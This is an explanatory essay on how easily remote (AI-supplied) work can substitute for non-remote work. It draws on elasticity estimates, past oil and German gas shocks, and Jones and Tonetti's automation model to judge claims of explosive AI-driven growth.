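Publication bias arises because researchers and journals prefer clear results that fit the theory. In 2021, the reviewers looked for missing estimates of σ itself. Researchers tend not to report estimates near or below zero because they make little sense in theory. Correcting for these missing estimates reduced the average from 1.9 to about 1, and giving more weight to the best-designed studies reduced it further. In the 2024 version, Havranek and colleagues corrected the estimates of 1/σ instead. The missing estimates are then values of 1/σ close to zero, which correspond to very high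 values of σ, so the correction raises the average σ.

The later version appeared in a journal, and correcting the ratio that most researchers estimate seems sounder. But the two answers have very different consequences. With Barnett's α of 0.34 and non-remote work fixed, a thousandfold increase in remote work would raise output about 240-fold if σ were 4, nearly as much as with his σ of 10. If σ were 0.75, output could never exceed 3.5 times its starting level.

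Graduates are also a doubtful stand-in for remote workers. Surgeons are skilled but can't work remotely, and many call-centre staff work remotely without a degree. The elasticity for graduates also depends partly on people taking one another's jobs. As Havranek and colleagues explain, a σ above one means employers can give a skilled worker a menial job, or fill a skilled post with an unskilled worker who is less productive in it. An unemployed graduate can clean offices, but a digital worker would need a robot to do so. The elasticity is therefore probably lower for digital workers than for graduates.

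The observed changes are also much smaller than the one Barnett projects. If graduates started at 10% of a workforce, they would have to reach 92%, a share no country has come near, for their ratio to other workers to rise a hundredfold.

### Food and everything else

Barnett based his pessimistic scenario on food, the least replaceable good he could think of, since a starving person has little use for a refrigerator. He wrote that studies often set the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods at about 0.5, and he treated this as a lower bound for the elasticity between remote and non-remote work.

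The source is a monetary policy paper, *What Measure of Inflation Should a Developing Country Central Bank Target?*, in which Anand, Prasad and Zhang (2015) ask whether a central bank should include food prices in its inflation target when many households are poor and cannot borrow. Their model needs a number for how people respond when food becomes more expensive. According to Carey, they assume values from 0.34 to 0.6, depending on how they treat the minimum people need to eat, and rely more on intuition than on solid estimates.

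Even a good estimate would describe how shoppers in a developing country divide their money. It would not put a lower bound on how easily firms can replace on-site work with remote work, and estimates for many pairs of inputs are below 0.5. If σ were 0.34, the output ceiling with non-remote work fixed would be 1.24 times today's output instead of 1.5. Barnett's pessimistic scenario therefore reasonably illustrates what happens when σ is low, but his source gives no reason to rule out an even lower σ.

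### What industries buy from one another

The lower values that Carey cites mostly concern purchases between industries, such as a carmaker's purchases of steel and plastic. Three are standard settings in a simulation by Baqaee and Farhi: 0.9 for consumers choosing between industries' products, 0.5 between an industry's own labour and capital and its purchased inputs, and 0.001 between different purchased inputs. These three values are calibrated, and Carey warns that such elasticities are notoriously hard to estimate.

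He also cites Enghin Atalay's 2017 estimates, which put the elasticity between purchased inputs close to zero. Atalay needed price changes that did not come from the purchasing industries, so he used changes in US military spending, which affect demand for some industries' products more than others. His method gives one elasticity for all industries and years.

Gosselin (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Sectoral Production and the Macro Effect of Sectoral Shocks*, drops that restriction. He used official tables of what 66 US industries bought from one another between 1997 and 2023. For example, if the price of steel rises by 10% relative to an industry's other purchases, and steel's share of the industry's purchasing budget rises by about 5%, the elasticity is 0.5, because the industry has cut back on steel by only half as much as the price rose. Gosselin compared every such pair of price and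 share changes within each industry, year by year. In all but three industries, the elasticity was between zero and one.

Within a typical industry, the estimated elasticities for different years had a standard deviation of 0.75, more than the typical spread between industries in any one year. Some of this variation is probably statistical noise, but the estimates still give little support to a projection that holds one elasticity fixed during an enormous change.

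Paul and Raju (2023), in *Nonlinear Propagation of Sectoral Productivity Shocks with Variable Elasticities of Substitution*, found that most pairs of industries' products are substitutes rather than complements. They calculated a separate elasticity for each pair among 35 industries, using data from 38 countries for 2005 and 2011. Their result doesn't directly contradict Gosselin's, because their measure allows for changes in how much an industry produces and covers six years, while Gosselin's covers one year at a time. But the finding that industries' products are complements may depend on the method and the period.

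The weighted average derived from Carey's model partly shows what these measurements imply about substitution between remote and non-remote work. Suppose remote work makes up 60% of costs in half of the economy and 8% in the other half, for an average of 34%. The elasticity between the two halves' products then has a weight of 30% in σ, and the elasticity between remote and on-site work within each industry has the other 70%. With an elasticity of 0.9 between products, σ would still be 10 if the within-industry elasticity were about 14. Lowering the elasticity between products to 0.001 would raise the required within-industry elasticity only to 14.3.

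Low elasticities between industries therefore can't disprove a σ of 10 today. They matter more for later growth, because a single inflexible industry can create a ceiling when industries' products are complements. Gosselin's estimates make complementarity more plausible for firms buying from one another. Neither he nor Atalay estimated how easily an industry can replace its bricklayers with people who work at computers.

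### Machines, software and workers

A much larger literature estimates the elasticity between capital and labour, that is, between machines and workers rather than between two kinds of work. Economists often use these estimates when they model AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing economies, treats the elasticity between AI and workers as its most important parameter. It cites Oberfield and Raval's estimates for US manufacturing but cautions that they concern traditional machinery.

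The average published estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor may be too high. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which average 0.9. After correcting for publication bias and two weaknesses in method, including the use of comparisons between countries, they arrived at 0.3.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, comes closer to AI by separating computers and software from other capital. The data cover nine broad industries in 12 countries for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. The estimated elasticity was 0.54 between capital and labour, 0.82 between information and communications technology (ICT) and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software alone and all other inputs. Dividing capital into three types and estimating every pair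 separately also gave elasticities that were all below one.

Official statistics may bias these estimates downwards. Bontadini and colleagues argue that official price figures miss much of the improvement in ICT quality. In their data, ICT became only 0.6% cheaper per year between 2011 and 2019. Suppose spending on ICT relative to wages falls by 0.5% for every 1% fall in its recorded relative price, which implies an elasticity of 0.5. If the true relative price fell four times as fast, the same change in spending would imply an elasticity of about 0.88. Underestimating the price decline could therefore explain an estimate well below one, but correcting this error alone would not raise the estimate above one.

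Errors in recorded spending could have a larger effect. Many firms now rent computing power and software over the internet, and national accounts treat much of this as a running expense instead of capital. If firms' true spending on ICT rose relative to wages while the price of ICT fell, the elasticity would be above one. When Bontadini and colleagues added these payments back for the United States, the income share of digital capital outside the software industry rose noticeably.

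They also found that software's share of US income had climbed sharply since 2017, mostly within the software industry. They left that industry out of their estimates because its pattern of substitution might differ. A rising share at a falling price suggests an elasticity above one, although other changes in technology could also raise the share. So software could be a small, flexible sector that an average over the rest of the economy would miss.

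### Short-run and long-run elasticities

Firms can usually replace an input more easily over ten years than within one, because they have time to change their machines, staff and contracts. *The Elasticity of Substitution between Skilled and Unskilled Labor*, a thesis that combines 684 estimates from 78 studies, concludes that skilled and unskilled workers are imperfect substitutes in the long run and that employers can substitute between them only to a limited extent in the short run.

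Gosselin's elasticities measure responses to price changes within a single year, so they probably understate how much industries could substitute between inputs over a decade. His other results support this. Price changes, together with changes affecting all of an industry's purchases, explain only 22% of the variation in spending shares. He interprets the rest as changes in how industries make things. These unexplained changes tended to be larger in the years after an industry had produced more patents that were frequently cited, as we would expect if new technology were changing what the industry needed to buy.

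But elasticities don't necessarily rise above one in the long run. Oberfield and Raval's long-run estimates for capital and labour are well below one.

The appropriate elasticity depends on how fast AI spreads. Suppose σ is 0.5 in the short run and 2 in the long run. The two values give similar output if remote work doubles, but after a thousandfold increase output would be 1.5 times its starting level with σ at 0.5 and 130 times with σ at 2. If remote work doubled every year for ten years, firms would still be adapting to one doubling when the next arrived. Output would therefore lie between those two figures, and a high long-run elasticity would not by itself produce explosive growth within the decade.

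### Firms that pay for AI

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) provides early direct evidence on AI and labour. It uses records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, to follow firms that had hired freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar less spent on these marketplaces was associated with about three cents more spent on OpenAI and Anthropic. Among moderately reliant firms, the figure was 30 cents.

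These are ratios of spending, but calculating an elasticity also requires prices. If a firm spends a dollar less on freelancers and three cents more on AI, it may be getting the same work much more cheaply, or it may be getting less work done. The comparison may also be imperfect, because the most reliant firms were spending unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, before ChatGPT. Stevens also could not observe other costs of using AI, such as paying engineers to set it up.

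Replacing freelancers explains little of these firms' spending on AI. Freelance marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share going to the two AI companies rose from zero to 2.85%, an increase more than five times as large as that drop.

A more basic limitation for the dispute between Barnett and Carey is that freelancers on these marketplaces mostly work remotely already. A firm that replaces a freelance copywriter with AI exchanges one kind of remote work for another. This supports Barnett's assumption that AI can add to the supply of remote work, but to estimate σ, an economist would need to observe how firms change their use of cleaners, drivers and electricians when remote work becomes cheap.

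### Changes of a hundredfold or more

No study has measured how easily remote work can replace non-remote work after a hundredfold increase in one relative to the other. In the pandemic calculation above, the number of people working from home rises less than eightfold, and most of them were doing the same work as before. In the data that Bontadini and colleagues used, the price of ICT relative to wages fell by just under a fifth between 2011 and 2019, whereas a hundredfold increase in remote work would cut its relative price by 99% if σ were one.

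Computing may be less of an exception than it looks. Computing power has become far more than a hundred times cheaper over the decades, but estimates of the elasticity between ICT and labour use official prices, which reflect only part of that fall. Much of the work computers took over, such as routine calculation, was also work a person could do at a desk.

Extending an estimate far beyond its data can produce impossible results. Bontadini and colleagues applied equations fitted to price falls of 0.6% a year to a simulation in which ICT prices fell by 10% a year. ICT's share of costs reached zero within 30 years, when its price was about a twentieth of its starting level. The equations would then have produced a negative share, so the researchers had to adjust the shares by hand. Firms would not stop paying for computers just because they had become twenty times cheaper. The equations describe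 small changes around the shares that firms have today, and a twentyfold fall in price is far outside that range.

The true elasticity at such prices could be higher or lower than today's. In Carey's examples, it falls as spending moves between sectors. Bontadini and colleagues point out that AI could also change how firms combine tasks, as Amazon did when it sold goods without shops. The elasticities could then rise above one, and this would not be visible in estimates from earlier decades.

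## How have the two kinds of model fared on past shocks?

Most measured elasticities describe small changes, but some past shocks were large. The price of crude oil rose about tenfold in the 1970s, and in 2022 Germany lost the supplier of more than half its gas. Economists have used both events to work out how much an economy's detailed structure matters when something essential runs short.

### Hulten's theorem

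The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that when an industry's productivity changes by a small enough amount, the effect on GDP depends only on the size of that change and the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Multiplying the two gives the change in GDP. If an industry's sales equal 4% of GDP, a 1% gain in its productivity raises GDP by 0.04%, and a 1% loss lowers GDP by the same amount.

The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which firms already use workers and materials where they are worth most. Moving them after a small shock therefore adds almost nothing to output, so only the shock's direct effect matters. Estimating that effect requires the industry's sales, but not its supply chain, its elasticities or how easily its workers could change jobs. The same reasoning explains why 1% more remote work raises output by 0.34% in Barnett's model, whatever the value of σ.

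*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows why Hulten's theorem fails for large shocks. Losing half of the electricity industry would hurt the US economy more than losing half of Walmart, even though each has sales of about 4% of GDP and the theorem therefore implies equal harm. Shoppers can go to other stores, but few firms can work without electricity. As electricity became scarce, its price would soar and its share of spending would rise, so each further 1% lost would do more harm than the last.

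They therefore add a second term for the change in the sales share. In the simplest case, every industry sells directly to consumers and workers cannot change industries. The formula is then

Δlog Y ≈ λ·x + ½·λ(1−λ)(1−1/θ)·x²,

where λ (lambda) is the industry's initial share of sales, x is the change in the logarithm of its productivity, and θ is the elasticity of substitution between industries' products. The first term is Hulten's theorem. The second is zero if θ is one and negative if θ is below one. Because x² is positive for gains and losses alike, complementarity makes losses larger and gains smaller. If θ is above one, it does the opposite.

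The next table applies Baqaee and Farhi's exact formulas for this simple economy to an industry with 4% of sales.

| θ | Can workers change industries? | Output if productivity halves | Output if productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes no difference | −2.7% | +2.8% |
| 0.5 | No | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| 0.5 | Yes | −3.2% | +2.4% |
| 0 | No | −50% | 0% |
| 0 | Yes | −3.8% | +2.0% |

If the industry's product has no substitute and workers cannot move into it from other industries, half of everything else the economy makes becomes useless. If workers can move, the industry's share of all workers rises from 4% to about 8%, and total output falls by less than 4%. The worst bottlenecks therefore occur only when a product has no substitute and workers cannot move into the industry that makes it.

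### Do detailed models fit the data better?

Baqaee and Farhi used data for 1960–2005 to build a model of 88 US industries that buy from one another, and simulated random productivity shocks of realistic size. They compared it with a nearly Cobb-Douglas version, in which Hulten's theorem holds even for large shocks.

The Cobb-Douglas version implies that industries' sales shares hardly change, but in the data they change a lot. Over four-year periods, the average variability of these shares was 0.27 in the data, 0.27 in the model with low elasticities and immobile workers, and 0.002 in the Cobb-Douglas version. The low-elasticity model's close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used this statistic to check their choice of elasticities and assumed that productivity shocks caused all the changes in shares.

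For the economy as a whole, the detailed model improves modestly on the Cobb-Douglas version. The standard deviation of aggregate productivity growth over four years was 3.0% in both the data and the detailed model, and 2.5% in the Cobb-Douglas version. Over single years, when shocks are smaller, it was 1.5% in the data, 1.2% in the detailed model and 1.1% in the Cobb-Douglas version.

The detailed model better explains why some industries matter more than their size suggests. Oil and gas has about the same sales share as retail trade, but a large negative shock to it does much more damage, because nearly every industry uses energy and workers from other industries cannot quickly switch to producing it. A positive shock helps much less than a negative one hurts, which agrees with the economist James Hamilton's finding that oil price rises affect the economy far more than falls do.

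The asymmetry applies to industries rather than individual firms. Customers switch easily between similar firms, so Baqaee and Farhi expect substitution to shrink losses and enlarge gains at the firm level.

The size of the effects also depends on the choice of elasticities. Paul and Raju compared their pair-by-pair elasticities with a single elasticity for all industries. In 27 of 35 industries, productivity changes widened income differences between countries in every version, but in some industries, such as chemicals and business services, the effect was larger when elasticities differed between pairs.

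### The oil shocks of the 1970s

Between 1972 and 1980, the price of crude oil rose from $3.50 to a peak of $37 a barrel, as oil exporters restricted supply and as revolution and war disrupted production in Iran and Iraq. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that by 1980 oil production was 13% below its previous trend.

By Hulten's theorem, this would have reduced world output by 1.8% of 13%, or 0.23%. Baqaee and Farhi include the second term by replacing the initial share with the average of the shares before and after the shock, which is 4.7%. The loss is then 0.61%, almost three times as large.

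The calculation shows that complementarity matters, but capturing it doesn't require a model with many industries. In an aggregate CES function with only two inputs, oil and everything else, σ must be about 0.08 for oil's share to rise from 1.8% to 7.6% when its supply falls by 13%. The function then gives a loss of about 0.5%, close to Baqaee and Farhi's figure. The first estimate is wrong because it assumes that oil's share stays the same, and an aggregate model with a low σ avoids this error by letting the share rise.

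The 0.61% figure is not a successful forecast either. Baqaee and Farhi calculated it using the share of spending that oil later reached, which nobody could have known in 1972, and they did not compare the result with a measured loss of world output.

The recessions that followed were deeper. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) cites Hamilton's estimate that US GDP fell by 2.5% after the first oil shock. Hamilton attributes much of the decline to lower consumer spending, especially on cars, and to the job losses that followed. Neither kind of production function includes these effects. Baqaee and Farhi also expect the loss to be larger if investment and employment can respond.

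### Decades of uneven progress

AI would make one part of the economy more productive rather than less, so a closer comparison is with industries whose productivity grew at different rates. The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that such differences slow growth. As goods from fast-improving industries become cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on goods whose production hardly improves. This is known as Baumol's cost disease.

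For example, suppose an economy has two equally large industries, with productivity growing by 3% a year in one and 0.5% in the other. Aggregate productivity initially grows by 1.75% a year. If θ is 0.5 and workers can move between industries, the faster industry's share of spending falls to about 31% after 66 years, and aggregate growth falls to about 1.3%, even though productivity in each industry is still growing at its original rate.

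Baqaee and Farhi measured this effect in US data for 1948–2014. Total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour, capital and other inputs, grew by about 68%. It would have grown by about 87% if each industry had improved at the same rate as it actually did but kept its 1948 share of sales. Shifts towards industries with slower productivity growth therefore reduced total growth over the period by about 19 percentage points.

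Here, a model with fixed shares projects too much growth. An aggregate model that treated the industries' products as substitutes would have projected even more, because spending in it would have moved towards the industries that improved fastest. The error is still small compared with those in Carey's examples. Uneven progress reduced productivity growth by roughly a fifth over 66 years and did not produce a ceiling.

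Complementarity may not explain all of it, because people might spend more on restaurant meals or medical care as they become richer, even if relative prices stay the same. Baqaee and Farhi's figure includes these income effects, so it can't serve as an estimate of θ.

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson used the idea of bottlenecks to link the US productivity slowdown to imbalances between sectors. La'O and Piga (2023) published a comment on their paper. Baqaee and Farhi's calculation doesn't settle whether imbalances caused the slowdown, because it takes each industry's progress as given and covers the whole period since 1948 without separating the years before growth slowed from the years after.

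### Germany without Russian gas

The clearest comparison between the two kinds of model comes from Germany. In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues predicted in *What if?* (2022) that German GDP would fall by 0.5–3% if the country stopped receiving Russian energy. Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas, much of it through pipelines that other suppliers could not easily replace.

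Many people in industry and politics expected far worse. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical company, asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. He and others feared a cascade in which a lack of gas would stop the production of glass, then bottles, then medicines. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6–12%.

The economists used two models. One was an aggregate CES function in which gas made up about 1% of inputs and everything else 99%. The other was a disaggregated model with 30 industries in each of 40 countries, plus a composite for the rest of the world. It used international input-output tables to trace how a shortage in one industry would affect its customers.

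*The ‘Baqaee-Farhi approach’ and a gas embargo* (2022), a critical presentation given at a workshop of the German Council of Economic Experts, sets out the estimates:

| Model | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Aggregate CES function | 1.5% and 2.3% |
| Multi-sector model | 0.2–0.3% |

The aggregate model therefore gave a loss at least five times as large as the multi-sector model's. The economists rounded the aggregate model's higher figure up to 3% to allow for effects they had left out, such as job losses caused by lower consumer spending.

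Some of the difference reflects real flexibility that the multi-sector model includes. A German factory that cannot replace gas can import a product that takes a lot of gas to make, instead of making it. BASF did this when it cut ammonia production in Germany and made more at its plants abroad. Such imports stop a shortage from spreading along the supply chain.

The rest may reflect caution, since the economists used the aggregate function for their worst case. The two models started with different elasticities between gas and other inputs, so the difference between their results is not an aggregation error as defined earlier. The critical presentation described the multi-sector estimate as implausibly low, about a tenth of what major German research institutes and the central bank expected.

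### A very small elasticity makes a large difference

The aggregate model could produce almost any loss, depending on σ. The next table shows the effect of a 20% cut in gas supply when gas initially accounts for 1% of spending. Moll and colleagues give the losses for σ = 0, 0.05 and 1, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

| σ | Loss of output | Gas's share of spending afterwards |
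|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 0.14 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% |

If nobody can replace any gas, a fifth of all other inputs become useless. But gas is such a small part of the economy that an elasticity of substitution of only 0.05 avoids most of the damage. An elasticity of 0.02 gives a depression and one of 0.05 gives an ordinary recession, but few industrial engineers could tell which applies by looking at a factory.

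The last column provides a check on extreme forecasts. In this model, output could fall by 12% only if gas took up nearly all of the country's spending. Moll and colleagues recommend checking what any such forecast implies about spending shares.

### What happened

Russia began to cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in the same months of the previous three years. Industry used 26% less, and households and small businesses 17% less. Additional supplies from Norway, the United States and other countries replaced most of the missing Russian gas.

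GDP nevertheless grew by nearly 2% in 2022. It fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated for most of 2023. Output in energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals and paper, fell by close to 20%, while output in other industries fell only slightly. Moll and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial cascade. In the Netherlands, industrial output rose even though industry's gas use fell by almost 30%.

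These results clearly contradict the forecasts of economic collapse. They do not show whether 0.3% or 2.3% was the better estimate, because both were losses relative to an economy with no cutoff, which nobody observed. Without the cutoff, German GDP might have grown by 2% in 2022, or by 4% as the country recovered from the pandemic.

The loss from the shortage can be estimated indirectly from gas's share of spending, which rose from about 1% to about 4%. In the aggregate model, that rise corresponds to a σ of 0.14 and a loss of about 0.5%. For a larger shortfall of 30%, Moll and colleagues calculate a loss of about 1% from a similar rise in the share. The true loss was therefore probably between the two models' estimates. This reasoning assumes that Germany's own shortage caused the high price, although gas prices rose across Europe.

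The economists had also assumed that Russian gas would stop at once in the spring, but deliveries continued until the summer, so firms had longer to adapt and Germany could fill its storage. Moll and colleagues calculate that an immediate stop would have left storage about 25% full at the end of the winter instead of 65%, which would still have been enough.

Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the predictions proved right but gives some of the credit to government policy. A production function assumes that firms and households face the true price of what they use. Instead of capping the price of gas, Germany paid households a fixed sum based on their past use, so at a market price of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household still saved 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it did not use. If the government had kept gas cheap for everyone, the same economy would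 have looked much less flexible.

### From gas shortages to abundant AI labour

The German case suggests that people who know individual production processes well can overestimate bottlenecks in the whole economy. AI-driven growth differs from that case in important ways, so the German experience is not enough reason to dismiss bottlenecks there.

One difference between the German gas shock and Barnett's model is the size of the scarce input. Gas was 1% of the German economy, while non-remote work is 66% of the economy in Barnett's model. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.05, a 20% cut in gas lowers output by 2.7%, but a 20% cut in non-remote work would lower it by 18%, nearly as much as if no substitution were possible.

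The change in proportions is also far larger. With constant returns to scale, multiplying remote work by 1,000 while non-remote work stays the same is equivalent to multiplying both by 1,000 and then removing 99.9% of the non-remote work. No modern economy has lost 99.9% of an input that earned two thirds of its income.

Germany could also import gas-intensive goods from less affected countries. Explosive growth refers to world output, however, and trade cannot relieve a bottleneck that affects every country. The oil shocks are a better guide in this respect because they affected the whole world.

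But substitution is easier when firms have more time. German firms had months to adapt, whereas an expansion of AI labour might take ten years or more. A glassworks, for example, can switch its furnace from gas to oil with enough notice, but not overnight.

A formula that works well for past shocks can still fail for much larger ones. Baqaee and Farhi's approximation closely tracks US productivity from 1948 to 2014. For a thousandfold increase in remote work, with α at 0.34, it gives the following results.

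| σ | Output, exact CES function | Hulten's theorem | With the second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 10.5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 303 | 10.5 | about 1,300 |

With σ at 0.5, the approximation implies that a vast supply of free labour would shrink the economy by 95%. This happens because the second term grows with the square of the shock, so it eventually outweighs the first. For changes this large, economists have to solve a complete model.

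The past cases also provide little evidence about the fall in σ that Carey describes. Oil and gas had few substitutes from the beginning, and the products of different industries appear to have been complements for decades. None of these economies started with an elasticity near 10. To test Carey's argument, economists would need to find an input that was easy to substitute for others and became hundreds of times more abundant, then check whether it kept replacing them.

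## What do models with bottlenecks project for AI?

Models can still produce explosive growth with a σ far below Barnett's 10. Jones and Tonetti assume a σ of 0.3 or lower, below even Barnett's pessimistic value, and in one of their simulations growth passes 30% a year within three decades. Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. These projections differ mostly because of their assumptions about how much work AI takes over, how quickly, and whether the extra output is invested in more automation.

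### A fixed set of essential tasks

Jones and Tonetti model a fixed set of tasks that are complements. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms automate the task once machines become cheaper than people. "Machines" covers all capital, including software.

At the moment a firm switches, the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Productivity growth is then

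g = b + s_K·d,

where b is baseline growth (people getting better at their tasks, plus general improvements), s_K is capital's share of income, and d is how much faster machines improve than people. For the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, the figures are

−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2% a year.

By this account, almost all productivity growth came from machines.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with better machines. Because tasks are complements, machines confined to the tasks they did in 1950 would have mattered less and less. By the same calculation, capital's share would have fallen to almost nothing, whereas it was actually 42% in 2023.

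### Measuring automation since 1950

There are no official statistics on the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that were essential to each sector and could in principle be done by people, then estimate how far each task was automated at different dates. For private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year.

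This rate of 1.7% a year fits the growth record well. As workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, the output ceiling rises at 1/(1−σ) times the rate at which those tasks shrink. With σ at 0.3, the ceiling rises by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year, close to the 2.3% annual growth in the model's measure of labour productivity over the period.

But the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If firms automated tasks half as fast as those estimates imply, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link'" in their results.

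Jones and Tonetti had firmer grounds for a low σ. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks already automated and also automate new tasks. Published elasticities between capital and labour include both responses, but σ covers only the first, so the published figures are an upper limit on σ. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues found an average of 0.3 after corrections, and Jones and Tonetti used that value in their March 2026 draft. A later version uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor.

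They also point to the income share of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. A σ below one predicts that an input's share will fall as the input becomes more abundant. This evidence is weaker if official figures miss much of what firms pay to rent computing power, as Bontadini and colleagues argue.

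### Slow acceleration, then an explosion

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. A fixed share of output pays for new ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people. Firms then automate more tasks, output rises, and research receives more money, in a loop that Jones calls a flywheel.

They simulate two cases. In the first, machines across the economy improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business. In the second, machines improve 9.5 points faster, as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls the second case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

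At the historical pace, growth speeds up for decades, but so slowly that hardly anyone would notice. In the March draft, growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%. The corresponding figures in Jones's slides of May 2026 are 2.6% and 15%.

At the computer industry's pace, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the newer figures, compared with just under 10% in the March draft. Income per person is 3.2 times what constant 2% growth would have produced by 2040 and about 23.5 times by 2050, which implies average growth of about 25% a year in the 2040s. Because growth is still accelerating, it would pass 30% in the second half of that decade. Soon afterwards income in the model becomes infinite, so by then the model no longer describes a real economy.

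These dates are best understood as the number of years after machines start improving faster. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, more than twice the actual trend. If machines everywhere began in 2026 to improve as computers do, the same path would lead to explosive growth in the early to mid 2050s.

The projections have also changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the gain at 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. According to Princeton's summary (2026) of their February talk, explosive growth might be delayed by 75 years.

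The outcome in the long run depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three cases:

- Machines eventually become good enough to do every task, and growth explodes.
- People always have to do 3% of tasks. Growth eventually slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the authors assume people improve.
- The share of tasks left to people approaches zero but never reaches it. Growth may or may not explode, depending on the strength of the flywheel.

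At the historical pace, the three paths look almost the same for 75 years, so economists could not tell from GDP figures in the coming decades which path the economy was on.

Even the second case allows a lot of growth along the way. With σ at 0.3, if people's tasks shrank from 19% of the total to 3%, concentrating all labour on them would raise output about 14-fold. Growth would be explosive if that rise took a decade, but at 1.7% a year it would take more than a century.

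### How strong is the flywheel?

For the third case, Jones and Tonetti derive a single number, Φ (phi), for the strength of the feedback:

Φ = [λ/(1−φ)] · [θ_l + θ_k·s_K/(1−s_K)].

The first bracket measures how much the stock of ideas grows when research spending grows. It is one third in both simulations because new ideas become harder to find. The second bracket measures how much ideas raise output. The strength of this effect is θ_l = 0.5 for people's work and θ_k for machines' work. θ_k is 4.13 at the historical pace and 9.96 at the computer industry's pace. In this case, capital's share of income, s_K, settles at about 36%.

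If Φ is above one, each round of feedback is stronger than the last and growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 at the historical pace and 2.06 at the computer industry's pace.

When Φ is below one, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is 0.95 and n is 1% a year, growth settles at 19% a year, though the economy needs well over a century to come close to that rate. Small changes in Φ make a large difference in this range. With the same population growth, the economy would settle at 9% growth if Φ were 0.90 and at 32%, above the threshold for explosive growth, if Φ were 0.97. The data are far too imprecise to distinguish these values. With a constant population, growth would eventually stop in all three cases.

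Bottlenecks also affect the timing in the fast case. Income would become infinite after 23 years in a simplified, one-equation version of the model, but it takes nearly 40 years in the full simulation of the March draft.

### Objections to the slow path

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as an account of the past but doubts that it should change the minds of people who expect fast growth from AI. Coey writes that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all the model's parts.

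One of Coey's objections is that the model assumes each new idea improves machines at every automated task by the same proportion, when in reality inventors have a strong incentive to work on bottlenecks. In the two-input CES function used earlier, with σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in remote work raises total spending on non-remote work from 0.66 to 1.37 times today's output. The market for a machine that could replace non-remote work would therefore roughly double, although a larger market does not guarantee that anyone can build the machine.

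Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third way to do a task, alongside people and ordinary machines. Firms could invest in them directly, and their number could grow much faster than the human population. This would speed up the early stages. But machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already accumulate without limit and completely replace people in any task they can do. The bottleneck comes from tasks that machines do badly or not at all. Digital workers would remove it only if they were good at those tasks, which for much physical work would require robots.

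AI might also help people with the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. An electrician who gets instant advice from an AI system may rewire a house faster. The model rules this out by making people and machines perfect substitutes within a task, which Coey argues may bias it towards slow growth. Jones and Tonetti would treat the advice and the wiring as separate tasks. Automating the advice leaves the electrician more time for wiring, so output rises, but only until wiring takes up the whole day.

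Coey's remaining objections are that AI could make research more productive, which would raise λ and φ, and that AI research could build directly on its own results. The model has only one stock of ideas, so an advance in AI counts the same as an advance in farming. Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones mainly about timing. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general work by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. If Jones's model used those dates, the two would roughly agree.

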